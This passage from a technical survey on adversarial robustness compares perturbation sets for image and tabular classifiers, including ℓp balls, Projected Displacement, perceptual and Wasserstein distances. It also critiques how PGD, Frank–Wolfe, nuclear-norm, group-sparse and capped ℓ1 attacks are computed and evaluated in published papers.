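The middle row is based on only about 21 images, but the other robust models in the study also did worse than the undefended one. Among models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, those trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack helped, but these models still did worse than the undefended one.

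The experiment also included a model with a proven robust accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model's label stays the same even under some perturbations that change the true label.

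Clean accuracy does not reveal the problem because MNIST contains features that are too robust. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and survives ℓ∞ noise of 0.4. A model can rely on this count and still have high clean accuracy, even though the count isn't what makes a digit an 8.

These budgets are about ten times the customary 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so the percentages do not apply to colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) in which ℓ∞ noise of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10, and an ImageNet example in which a perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print. Both budgets are three to four times the customary ones, so it remains unclear how often labels change at the customary budgets.

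ℓ2 balls have the same problem when the object is small. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a perturbation of ℓ2 length 19. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible.

### Harmless changes outside ℓp balls

*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift can have a large ℓp length even when people barely notice it, because it moves every edge in the picture. Several studies have compared ℓp lengths with human judgement. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested pixel norms for every p from 0 to infinity, along with earth mover's distance (the work needed to move one image's intensity to match the other's), a structural similarity index and distances inside a deep network. None matched human perception. The study also surveyed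 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of them because other papers did.

In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants picked the five images closest to a source image from a set of up to 20. Their rankings agreed with one another but differed from the ℓ1 ranking. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues also found that ℓp norms do not correlate with human judgements of how faithful an adversarial image is to the original.

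These studies test whether people notice a change or find two images similar, which is a stricter test than whether the true label stays the same. A photograph of a lionfish with its colours shifted looks different but still shows a lionfish. A set that matched human perception perfectly would therefore leave out many changes that keep the true label.

### Projected Displacement

Muthukumar and colleagues build the perturbation set from the labels instead. At an input x, they call a direction u of unit ℓ2 length unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. Let g(x, u) be the distance to the first such change. The Projected Displacement (PD) threat of a perturbation δ is

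d(x, δ) = max over unsafe u of max(u·δ, 0) / g(x, u).

u·δ is the length of δ's projection on u, so each ratio compares how far δ goes in an unsafe direction with how far it can go before the label changes. The perturbation set contains every δ with d(x, δ) ≤ ε. When ε = 1, no δ in the set changes the label, because any δ that does would point in an unsafe direction and be longer than g in that direction. The set varies with the input and, unlike a norm ball, can include δ while excluding −δ.

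The set that PD threat allows can still leave out harmless changes. In the two-feature problem, the exact set at (2, 0.5) is the inside of a parabola that has this point as its focus and touches the class boundary at the nearest point. The set lets x₁ fall by 1.56 or rise by 2.56, although the label would stay the same if x₁ fell by almost 4 or rose by any amount. The limits are tighter because a change in x₁ alone has a component along unsafe directions that mostly lower x₂, and the boundary is close in those directions. If we measure each feature in its own standard deviations, the allowed fall in x₁ grows to 3.31, so PD threat depends on units, just as ℓ2 length does.

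Computing g exactly would require knowing the true label everywhere. Muthukumar and colleagues estimate it from 50 training images of every other class. Each such image z gives an unsafe direction, from x towards z, and they assume that the label changes halfway. The estimated threat is the largest value of

2(z − x)·δ / ‖z − x‖₂²

over the chosen images, or zero if all the values are negative. For each z, the condition that this is at most ε is a linear inequality in δ, which defines a half-space. The set is the intersection of these half-spaces, so it is convex. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes there are 999 × 50 = 49,950 of them.

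### The ImageNet comparison

To test the estimate, Muthukumar and colleagues applied common corruptions such as noise, blur and snow to 5,000 ImageNet images and counted them all as safe. They used the difference between two photographs of different classes as an unsafe change. They compared PD with pixel norms and with DreamSim, a neural network fine-tuned on human judgements of similarity. Any ℓ∞ limit that excluded the unsafe changes also excluded many corruptions. Some limits on PD and on DreamSim excluded the unsafe changes but kept most corruptions. These results use averages over images, so such a limit can still fail on a particular photograph.

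The paper's figures for a photograph of a lionfish show where the measures differ. The corruptions are at the highest of five severity levels, and the ℓ2 column is rescaled.

| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | PD | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of class | 0.90 | 0.40 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
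| Brightness | 0.47 | 0.26 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 0.22 | 1.87 | 0.49 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 0.38 | 2.53 | 0.53 |

At the paper's limits of 1 for PD and 0.25 for DreamSim, PD accepts the noise and rejects the brighter image, while DreamSim does the reverse. PD's results follow from its formula, since random noise has almost no projection on the difference between two photographs, but extra brightness has a large projection on the difference between x and any much brighter photograph. Fog and snow also brighten a picture. PD clearly improves on ℓ∞ here, but its advantage over ℓ2 on this photograph is mostly in how it treats noise.

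### How the estimate depends on the training images

The estimated threat is a maximum over the chosen images, so adding images can raise it but not lower it. In the two-feature problem, lowering x₂ by 1.2 from (2, 0.5) changes the label. If the only example from class −1 is its mean, (−2, −0.5), this change has a threat of 0.14. Adding an example at (0, −0.8) raises the threat to 0.55, which still leaves the change inside the set. Adding a rarer example at (1, −1) raises the threat to 1.11, which excludes the change.

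To choose images for each class, Muthukumar and colleagues start with a random one and repeatedly add the image whose pixel vector makes the widest angle with those already chosen. This covers the variety within a class but doesn't target images near x or near the class boundary. They note that the result depends on the first image but report no comparison of different starts. They checked that replacing a training image with one from another class always had a threat above 1, which required 20 chosen images per class. This check covers only complete replacements, and the smallest change that alters a label may look quite different from a complete replacement.

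For example, the estimated set very probably contains the change from goldfinch to pineapple, which has an ℓ2 length of 19. The estimated threat of δ is at most 2‖δ‖₂ divided by the distance from x to the nearest chosen image, so the threat of this change can exceed 1 only if a chosen image lies within an ℓ2 distance of 38 from the original. At 224 × 224 pixels, two images that close differ by less than about 10% of the pixel range (root mean square), and unrelated photographs usually differ by much more.

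The estimate also assigns zero threat to a perturbation of any size if it is perpendicular to every chosen difference. An image of this size has 150,528 numbers, about three times the number of half-spaces, so at least 100,578 independent directions meet this condition.

### Robust accuracy on the PD set

Muthukumar and colleagues also tested six leading ImageNet models on perturbations that satisfy both an ℓ∞ limit and a PD limit. All six had higher robust accuracy than under the ℓ∞ limit alone. The best, ConvNeXt-L, rose from 25% to 32%, and XCiT-L12 rose from 4% to 17%, moving from last place to fifth.

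They interpret the increase as a sign that the PD limit removes unsafe perturbations, but their choice of ε makes this doubtful. Their definition of the set applies ε = 16/255 to both limits, so the PD threat must be below 0.063 instead of 1. At this resolution, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 16/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 24.3, and its threat can exceed 1 only if a chosen image is unusually close to x. Nearly all the perturbations that the PD limit removed must therefore have had threats between 0.063 and 1, which are safe under the paper's own theory.

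The attack was also weaker than it could have been. The evaluation ran standard AutoAttack against the ℓ∞ ball and then moved the result into the PD set, without searching that smaller set for the worst perturbation. True robust accuracy may therefore be lower than these figures, and the change in XCiT-L12's rank may be partly due to the attack.

PD can use extra information about the task. One variant ignores pixels outside the main object, which lowered the threat of a background change from 1.4 to 0 and raised that of a foreground change from 0.68 to 1.78. Another assigns a higher threat to changes towards similar classes, so a model can be less stable to changes from one dog breed towards another than to changes from a dog towards a fire engine. Both variants gave almost the same robust accuracies as plain PD.

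### Perceptual distances

Another way to choose the set is to measure similarity with a neural network. LPIPS compares two images by their activations inside an image classifier. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses it to define a perturbation set containing every image within a given LPIPS distance of the original. Its human study covered seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. LPIPS based on AlexNet, an early image classifier, had a correlation of 0.94 with how noticeable the attacks were. This result seems to conflict with the negative result for deep networks in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, but the two studies tested different distances on different perturbations, and AlexNet was the best of the networks compared.

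The main objection is that an attacker can fool the distance network too. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that imperceptible perturbations often reverse a metric's similarity rankings, while human judgements stay the same. If an invisible change can sharply raise the distance, the set leaves out harmless changes. An attacker would benefit more from the opposite error, in which the network assigns a small distance to a change that alters the true class. Optimising an attack inside the set could find such errors, since it searches for any damaging change with a small network distance. Ghazanfari and colleagues have since proposed LipSim (2023), a perceptual distance with provable robustness.

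PD doesn't rely on a trained network that an attack could fool, although its estimate has large gaps. Its set is convex, which makes it easier to use in an attack than the nonconvex sets defined by DreamSim. Perceptual distances also need people who can judge similarity, which is hard to arrange for credit or medical records.

### Perturbed records in tables

Tabular data complicate the idea of a true label. An image is usually labelled by what it shows, but a loan record describes a person, and falsifying the record doesn't change whether that person will repay. If the person's circumstances really change, the label may change too. Anyone defining a perturbation set for records therefore has to specify whether the attacker falsifies the record or changes the facts it describes.

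He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, ran five attacks on five datasets and checked whether the altered records were still plausible. One attack, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that crosses a model's decision boundary. When used against a neural network on 6,513 records from the Adult income dataset, it changed race in 9.95% of cases, sex in 5.3% and marital status in 16.83%. Three other attacks aren't designed to protect these features either, and left them unchanged only because of how the experiment encoded categories.

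Individual records show stranger results. COMPAS is a dataset on criminal defendants, labelled by their risk of reoffending. In one record, DeepFool changed an 80-year-old with no prior offences into an 18-year-old with 38, but left the age category at "Greater than 45". The model's prediction changed from "Medium-Low" to "High". If the new facts were true, "High" might well be correct. In a diabetes dataset, LowProFool, an attack designed for tabular data, raised one patient's body mass index from about 30 to 67 and glucose from below 90 to 199. Because He and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, they do not show how common such changes are.

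The study also measured how far the attacks moved each record, using the Mahalanobis length of the change. On the diabetes data with logistic regression, the average was 0.138 for PGD and 0.033 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a minimal perturbation. These lengths don't show whether the altered records are plausible.

*Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (Mathov, Levy and colleagues, 2020) gives a stricter definition. A valid record must keep its immutable features unchanged, and its probability given the original label must exceed a threshold. The second condition also excludes many label changes, because a record typical only of the other class would fail it.

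They tested an attack based on this definition on loan applications, intensive-care patients and Airbnb listings, using 500 records per dataset. The attacker trained a neural network as a stand-in for the real targets, which were tree-based models. The attack fooled the stand-in on 94% to 99.8% of records while changing only 2.3 to 5.3 features on average. The same altered records fooled the tree-based models 14% to 38% of the time, or 30% to 61% when the attack chose features by their importance to the target.

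However, the attack enforces only part of the definition. It protects immutable features and gives each feature a possible value, but it does not check that the values are possible together. For example, it would rule out a fractional number of children but would allow a year of death before the year of birth. Mathov and colleagues do not measure how well their attack preserves such relations and leave this to future work.

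## Computing the worst perturbation in the set

Once we have a perturbation set, we need to find the δ in it that increases the loss most. If the score is linear, a formula gives this δ. For a neural network, we have to search for it, and a poor search makes the network look more robust than it is.

### The formula for a linear score

An attacker can lower the score w·x of a point in class +1, or raise that of a point in class −1, by at most ε times the dual norm of w. The classifier is therefore robust to every perturbation in the set exactly when y(w·x) is greater than this bound.

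For an ellipsoid, we can derive the best move by changing variables. Let u = A^(−1/2)δ. The condition δᵀA⁻¹δ ≤ ε² becomes ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε, an ordinary round ball, and the change in score w·δ becomes (A^(1/2)w)·u. In a round ball, the best move is directly against the vector A^(1/2)w for the full distance ε. Converting back to δ gives, for the positive class,

δ = −εAw/√(wᵀAw),

which lowers the score by ε√(wᵀAw). For the negative class the sign is reversed.

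For the nuclear norm ball, the worst perturbation is −εu₁v₁ᵀ, where u₁ and v₁ are the left and right singular vectors for the largest singular value of the weight matrix W. A rank-one perturbation −εabᵀ, with unit vectors a and b, lowers the score by ε·aᵀWb, which is largest when a = u₁ and b = v₁.

The next table applies the formulas to the classifier 2x₁ + 8x₂ from the two-feature problem, for a point in class +1.

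| Perturbation set | ε | Change in (x₁, x₂) | Drop in score | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.5 | (0, −0.5) | 4.00 | 7.9% |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | (−0.12, −0.49) | 4.12 | 8.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.5 | (−0.5, −0.5) | 5.00 | 14.4% |
| Ellipsoid, A = Σ | 1.457 | (−1.03, −0.26) | 4.12 | 8.5% |

The ellipsoid's budget is set to give the same drop as the ℓ2 attack, but the ℓ2 attack changes x₂ about four times as much as x₁, while the ellipsoid attack does the reverse. The ellipsoid attack moves the input straight towards the mean of the other class, because w = Σ⁻¹μ and so Aw = ΣΣ⁻¹μ = μ.

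### PGD and Frank–Wolfe

Near an input x, a network's loss is approximately linear: L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, where g is the gradient, so we can use the formulas above with g in place of −w. Doing this once with the ℓ∞ ball gives the fast gradient sign method, δ = ε·sign(g). But the gradient changes as δ grows, so stronger attacks recompute it many times. PGD takes a short step each time, along g for an ℓ2 ball or sign(g) for an ℓ∞ ball, and then projects δ back onto the set if the step took it outside.

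The Frank–Wolfe method avoids the projection by never leaving the set:

1. Compute the gradient g at x + δ.
2. Find the point v in the set for which g·v is largest.
3. Replace δ with (1 − γ)δ + γv, where γ is between 0 and 1.

The second step, called the linear step, applies the worst-case formula for a linear score. The new δ is an average of two points in the set, so it stays in the set if the set is convex. A common choice is γ = 2/(k + 2) at iteration k, counting from zero. The first iteration then moves δ all the way to v, and later iterations make progressively smaller corrections.

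The perturbations built by Frank–Wolfe also reflect the structure of the set. On an ℓ1 ball, each v changes a single number, so a perturbation built in ten steps changes at most ten numbers. On a nuclear ball, each v has rank one, so ten steps give a matrix of rank at most ten.

| Set | Linear step | Nearest-point projection |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε·sign(g) | clip each coordinate to ±ε |
| ℓ2 | εg/‖g‖₂ | rescale δ to length ε |
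| ℓ1 | put all of ε on the largest entry of g | shrink every entry by the same amount, found by a search |
| Ellipsoid | εAg/√(gᵀAg) | shrink each principal direction differently, after a search |
| Group | put all of ε on the group with the longest gradient | shrink every group's length by the same amount, found by a search |
| Nuclear | εu₁v₁ᵀ from the top singular pair of g | compute all singular values and shrink them by the same amount |

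Both operations are trivial for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls, so computation time gives no reason to prefer one method. The difference is greatest for the nuclear ball, where an iterative method can find the top singular pair from a series of matrix–vector products, whereas the projection generally needs the full singular value decomposition. For ellipsoids, the matrix A can be too large to use. A full A for an ImageNet image with 150,528 numbers has about 23 billion entries, so in practice A has to be diagonal or have some other simple structure.

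A faster step saves much time only if the step takes up a large part of the total running time. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, timed ten iterations of Frank–Wolfe and PGD on ℓ1 balls. With a small CIFAR-10 network, Frank–Wolfe took 13 milliseconds per image and PGD took 1,305. With a vision transformer of 86 million parameters, a version of Frank–Wolfe with momentum took 3.9 seconds and PGD took 4.0. The saving almost disappeared on the larger model, probably because computing its gradients took most of the time.

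Their comparison of attack strength is less reliable. The largest ℓ1 budget on CIFAR-10 was 64/255, or about 0.25 for the whole image. At that budget, Frank–Wolfe reduced the small network's accuracy from 94.37% to 92.08%, while PGD reduced it only to 94.19%. But PGD spread the budget over about 2,950 of the image's 3,072 numbers, which is a poor use of an ℓ1 budget. A step along sign(g) would cause this, since it changes every number by the same amount and the projection then shrinks those changes equally. For the transformer, the ten-step Frank–Wolfe results are identical to those for the small network, including the average number of changed entries. This looks like a copying error, because the one-step and five-step versions barely reduced the transformer's accuracy.

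They also tested two refinements of Frank–Wolfe. One adds momentum to the gradient, and the other can take weight away from points v chosen earlier. Neither clearly improved on the basic method.

### Rescaling is not projection on an ellipsoid

When δ leaves an ℓ2 ball, the nearest point inside lies on the line back to the centre, so we can project δ by rescaling it. For an ellipsoid, rescaling still gives an allowed perturbation on the surface, but not the nearest one, so the attack can converge to a perturbation that isn't the worst in the set.

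Erdemir and colleagues make this mistake in their formula for PGD on the set ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε. They step along the ordinary gradient and, if δ is too long, multiply it by ε/‖Ωδ‖. Against a linear classifier, every step points along −w, and rescaling never turns δ. A random start doesn't help either, because rescaling keeps shrinking the part of δ that is not along w. The attack therefore ends at

δ = −εw/√(wᵀA⁻¹w).

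In the two-feature problem, with A = Σ and ε = 1.457, this perturbation is (−0.09, −0.36). It lowers the score by 3.09, while the worst perturbation in the set lowers it by 4.12, so the measured robust error is 4.1% when the true value is 8.5%. The attack is equivalent to an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.37, because the ellipsoid affects only the perturbation's length.

The rescaled attack can lose much more strength when the ellipsoid is more elongated. Let κ be the largest eigenvalue of A divided by the smallest. By Kantorovich's inequality, the rescaled attack on a linear classifier achieves at least a fraction 2√κ/(1 + κ) of the true worst drop, and exactly that fraction for some weights. In the example, κ is 16, so the minimum is 47%. When κ is 10,000, the attack may achieve only 2%.

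The correct Euclidean projection multiplies the component of δ along each eigenvector of A by λ/(λ + t), where λ is the eigenvalue and a one-dimensional search finds t. This shrinks δ most in the directions where the ellipsoid is narrow. In the example, with steps of length 1.5, the total drop in the score is 3.46 after one step, 3.77 after two and 3.95 after three, and approaches 4.12.

Running the whole attack in the variable u = A^(−1/2)δ is simpler, because the set becomes a round ball, where rescaling is the nearest-point projection. The gradient with respect to u is A^(1/2)g, so in the original variables the attack steps along Ag instead of g. In the example, Ag points straight at the other class mean, and the attack achieves the full drop of 4.12 as soon as it reaches the surface. Erdemir and colleagues' rescaling formula is therefore correct if each step first multiplies the gradient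 by A.

Erdemir and colleagues tested their defences on attacks from other work, so the mistake does not inflate the robustness they report. But if they trained as their formula describes, the training perturbations were weaker than the ellipsoid allows, and probably closer to ordinary ℓ2 perturbations than they intended.

Their formula for ordinary ℓp balls also rescales δ for every p, which is correct only for p = 2. With the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5, normalised gradient steps followed by rescaling would move the example by (−0.125, −0.5) and lower the score by 4.25 instead of the maximum of 5. Their adversarial training uses p = 2, so this second error does not affect it.

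### Nuclear-norm attacks

*Minimally Distorted Structured Adversarial Attacks* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2022) gives the fullest results for Frank–Wolfe on the nuclear ball. Its claim of "near zero" accuracy at half of PGD's ℓ2 distortion is based on tests of a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255.

| Attack | Budget | Accuracy | Average ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.02% | 0 |
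| Nuclear, Frank–Wolfe | 1 | 38.30% | 1.45 |
| Nuclear, Frank–Wolfe | 3 | 16.80% | 3.82 |
| Nuclear, Frank–Wolfe | 5 | 6.62% | 5.80 |
| ℓ∞, PGD | 2/255 | 42.07% | 2.97 |
| ℓ∞, PGD | 4/255 | 34.52% | 5.90 |
| ℓ∞, PGD | 8/255 | 18.90% | 11.69 |

The "near zero" accuracy is thus 6.62%, which the nuclear attack reaches at half the ℓ2 length of the strongest PGD attack. A PGD attack of about the same ℓ2 length as the nuclear attack leaves 34.52%. The gap is large, but PGD here is an ℓ∞ attack, the kind this model was trained to resist. Showing that low rank helps would require comparing the nuclear attack with an ℓ2 attack of the same length on the same model.

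A nuclear-norm budget of 1 may permit longer perturbations than an ℓ2 budget of 1. A matrix's ℓ2 length can't exceed its nuclear norm, yet the perturbations with a nuclear budget of 1 have an average ℓ2 length of 1.45. This is probably because each of the three colour channels gets the full budget, which allows an ℓ2 length of up to √3 times the stated radius.

Despite this advantage, the nuclear attack was not clearly stronger than good ℓ2 attacks. The next table shows the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network that Kazemi and colleagues trained against ℓ2 perturbations.

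| Budget | Nuclear, 20 steps | ℓ2 PGD, 20 steps | ℓ2 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67.22% | 69.38% | 66.63% |
| 1.0 | 33.31% | 41.01% | 33.37% |
| 1.5 | 11.54% | 18.86% | 9.57% |

The nuclear attack is stronger than plain PGD. It matches AutoAttack at a budget of 1 but is weaker at the other two budgets. On ImageNet, the accuracy of an ℓ2-trained model under the nuclear attack rose from 54.24% to 57.9% when the budget grew from 1 to 1.5. The larger ball contains the smaller one, so if these figures are right, the attack missed more damaging perturbations at the larger budget.

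There is also little support for the idea that low-rank attacks are especially effective against the matrix-completion defence. On CIFAR-10, the nuclear attack with a budget of 3 reduced accuracy to 4.01% on the smallest of three defended networks, compared with 4.99% for ℓ∞ PGD. PGD was stronger on the other two, reducing accuracy to 12.73% and 9.14%, compared with 16.04% and 17.81% for the nuclear attack.

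The best argument for the nuclear attack is that it seems to alter the picture very little. On 1,000 ImageNet images, a nuclear attack with a budget of 3 reduced accuracy to 24.9%, and ℓ∞ AutoAttack at 8/255 reduced it to 25.2%. The structural similarity between the original and altered images, where 1 means identical, was 0.99 for the nuclear attack and 0.89 for AutoAttack. However, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* found that a structural similarity index was among the measures that failed to match human perception, so people may not see the same difference.

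### Group-sparse attacks

When the group norm bounds the perturbation, Frank–Wolfe can add one patch at a time. Limiting the number of changed groups directly is harder because the set of allowed perturbations isn't convex, so Frank–Wolfe's averaging step can produce a perturbation outside it.

*Structured Adversarial Attack* gets around this by splitting the problem into simpler parts with ADMM, which solves the parts in turn and gradually forces their solutions to agree. *Sparse-PGD* adds a mask with one entry per group, equal to 1 if the attack may change that group and 0 if not, and uses the mask to approximate the group count. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* replaces the count with a smooth function that gradient methods can handle.

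*Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) keeps the exact count but moves it from the constraint into the objective. The attack minimises

f(x + δ) + λ × (number of changed groups),

where f is low when the attack succeeds, λ is the price of changing a group, and an ℓ∞ limit applies to every pixel. After each gradient step, the attack can decide on each group separately. It either resets the group to zero or keeps the change, clipped to the limit, and it keeps the change only if the benefit exceeds the price. The method converges to a critical point, where small adjustments bring no further gain, but this may not be the best choice of groups.

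*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* reports a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attack that uses a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed budget can often succeed by changing more groups, so the success rate means little without the number and size of the changes.

Kazemi and colleagues report the number of changed pixels for their nuclear group norm, which confines low-rank changes to patches. They attacked an ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 network with 90% clean accuracy, using 1,000 images. The plain nuclear attack, with a budget of 1, reduced accuracy to 32.6% and changed almost all of the 1,024 pixels. The group version, with a budget of 3, reduced accuracy to 34.6% and changed only 225 pixels on average, but its perturbations were larger, with an ℓ2 length of 2.02 instead of 1.64.

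Their comparison with *Structured Adversarial Attack* is harder to trust. They report that, on the same network, the older attack left 57.8% accuracy with an ℓ2 length of 44.87 and a largest pixel change of 2.05. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no valid perturbation can change one by more than 1. The attack may have run on inputs with a different scale, in which case its lengths are not comparable with the others.

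### Wasserstein attacks

The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, measures how much brightness must move, and how far, to turn one image into another. If moving one unit of brightness by one pixel adds 1 to the distance, then shifting a single bright pixel by one place gives a tenth of the distance that shifting it by ten places does. The ℓ2 length of the change is the same in both cases, because one pixel goes dark and another lights up.

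A transport plan Π lists how much brightness moves from each pixel i to each pixel j, and a matrix C lists the cost per unit of each move. The distance between two images is the smallest total cost of any plan that turns one into the other. The attacker can change the image by a distance of at most ε times its total brightness. Against a linear score with weights w, moving one unit from pixel i to pixel j lowers the score by wᵢ − wⱼ at a cost of Cᵢⱼ, so the attacker looks for moves that lower the score the most per unit of cost. The attacker can move only brightness already in the image, so the shape of the perturbation set depends on the image, unlike that of a norm ball.

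Projecting onto the Wasserstein ball is difficult because it means choosing a new image and a transport plan together, and an image with n pixels has n² possible moves of brightness between pixels. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) made this manageable by adding an entropy term, which favours plans that spread the brightness widely. The resulting projection is approximate but always stays inside the ball.

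But the approximate projection can land much too far inside the ball. In *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) generated two random vectors 0.797 apart and projected one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other. The exact projection is 0.5 from the center. The approximate one was only 0.267 away. This distance rose to 0.437 as they reduced the entropy term, but reducing the term further caused numerical problems. With a radius of 1, the vector being projected was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the approximation still pulled it to between 0.356 and 0.555 from the center.

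Wu and colleagues instead search over transport plans. A plan must move out exactly the brightness that each pixel has, and its total cost must stay within the budget. They put a penalty weight on the transport cost and, with that weight fixed, solve the projection for each pixel separately. They raise the weight if the combined plan's cost is over the budget and lower it if the cost is under. Repeatedly halving the range of possible weights leads to the exact projection.

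A Frank–Wolfe version of the attack replaces the projection with a linear step. For an image of n pixels, this step takes time proportional to n² for each trial value of the Lagrange multiplier, compared with n² log n for the projection. If brightness may move only within a k × k neighbourhood, the times fall to nk² for the linear step and nk² log k for the projection.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.005, the earlier attack reduced a network's accuracy to 65.6%, and the new ones reduced it to 3.4%. If transport is measured by distance in pixels, this budget lets the attacker move 0.5% of the image's brightness by one pixel. The attacks nominally search the same perturbation set, so most of the apparent robustness under the earlier attack came from its inaccurate search.

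A second problem is that the original attack projected onto the Wasserstein ball and then clipped every pixel to the range from 0 to 1, which can take the image back outside the ball. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) found that this rarely mattered for the original attack, which often used less than half its budget. But with stronger attacks, which reach the edge of the ball, clipping put the images over budget by 50% on average and sometimes by more than 200%. The paper therefore derives a projection that enforces the ball and the pixel limits together.

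Wu and colleagues leave the pixel limits out of their main optimisation, so the way they restore those limits afterwards partly determines how much of the fall to 3.4% is legitimate.

### Capped ℓ1 attacks

Clipping can also make an attack too weak. Suppose an ℓ1 attacker in the two-feature problem has a budget of 0.5 but may change each feature by at most 0.3. The uncapped attack changes (x₁, x₂) by (0, −0.5). Clipping this gives (0, −0.3), which lowers the score by 2.4 and leaves 0.2 of the budget unused. The best perturbation under both limits is (−0.2, −0.3), which lowers the score by 2.8. In general, the attacker starts with the feature that has the largest weight, changes it up to the cap, and moves to the next largest until the budget runs out.

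*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) studies this combination of limits on image perturbations. Its projection shrinks every change by the same amount, then clips the result to the cap and the valid pixel range. A one-dimensional search finds the shrinkage that meets the ℓ1 budget. The attack repeats this projection after every step, so it can use the budget freed by the cap in one place to make changes elsewhere.

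They compared projecting at every step with clipping a finished attack, using 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, an ℓ1 budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255. With APGD, a form of PGD that adapts its step size, the attack fooled the model on 92.2% of images when projected at every step and 46.7% when clipped afterwards. With FMN, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation, the success rate was 91.9% with projection and 3.8% with clipping. Clipping weakens FMN more because FMN stops near the decision boundary, where removing even a little of the perturbation can make the model classify the image correctly again. Muthukumar and colleagues used a similar shortcut when they moved finished ℓ∞ attacks into their Projected Displacement set.

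The main experiment measured how tight the cap could be before the attacks lost much of their strength. It covered three attacks on six combinations of undefended model and dataset. In all 18 cases, a cap between 2/255 and 32/255 kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success. At the tightest such cap, the median attack kept 97% of its success, while its largest pixel change fell by 80%. The 97% is less informative than the range of caps because it is partly a result of the selection rule, which excludes any cap that keeps less than 95%.

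The cap spread the change over more values, and not simply because the capped attacks used less of the budget. Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped APGD attack on each image with the same total change as the capped attack. On ImageNet, the median largest change to any one value was 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it. The number of values that carried most of the change, measured by ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², was 215 without the cap and 1,770 with it.

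Some capped attacks succeeded more often than uncapped ones, even though every capped perturbation is also available to the uncapped attacker. On an ImageNet vision transformer, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255, so the uncapped search evidently missed many successful perturbations. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the capped attack's lead fell from 4 points to 2 when both attacks had five runs instead of one. The percentages of success retained are therefore relative to uncapped attacks that were weaker than they could have been.

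APGD kept 96.6% of its success against a CIFAR-10 model adversarially trained on ℓ1 attacks when the cap was 32/255. Against two transformers adversarially trained on ℓ∞ attacks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, it kept less than 95% with every cap tested, even one as loose as 64/255. This is plausible because those models had learned to resist small changes to every pixel, and a cap allows only small changes.

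## Finding which directions the attack exploits

An attack usually moves an input in many directions at once, and some of them do far more damage than others. A defender who finds the most damaging directions knows what to protect. These directions can also show whether the model relies on fragile features of the data or is unpredictable in directions its training data didn't cover.

### Each direction's share of the damage

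Suppose the attack matrix A is diagonal in the chosen basis, with entries aᵢ. The worst perturbation then lowers a linear score by ε√(Σⱼaⱼwⱼ²), and direction i accounts for a share

aᵢwᵢ² / Σⱼaⱼwⱼ²

of the squared drop. Its share of the drop itself is the same, because the worst perturbation moves the input in proportion to aᵢwᵢ, and each unit of movement changes the score by wᵢ.

For the classifier 2x₁ + 8x₂, x₂ accounts for 64/68 = 94% of the damage under the ℓ2 attack. Under the ellipsoid attack with A = Σ, each feature contributes 4 and so accounts for 50% of the damage.

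A direction has a large share when the model weights it heavily and the perturbation set allows large movements along it. The data often vary little in these directions. The best classifier for independent Gaussian features has weights μᵢ/σᵢ², so under an ℓ2 attack the share is proportional to μᵢ²/σᵢ⁴. Two equally informative features have the same μᵢ/σᵢ, so their shares are inversely proportional to their variances. In the example, x₂ has a sixteenth of the variance of x₁ and sixteen times the share. With A = Σ, the share is proportional to μᵢ²/σᵢ², so the attack exploits each feature in proportion to how much it helps the classifier.

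The size of the change to a feature can be a poor guide to the damage it does. The ellipsoid attack puts 94% of its squared length in x₁, but its changes to the two features do equal damage.

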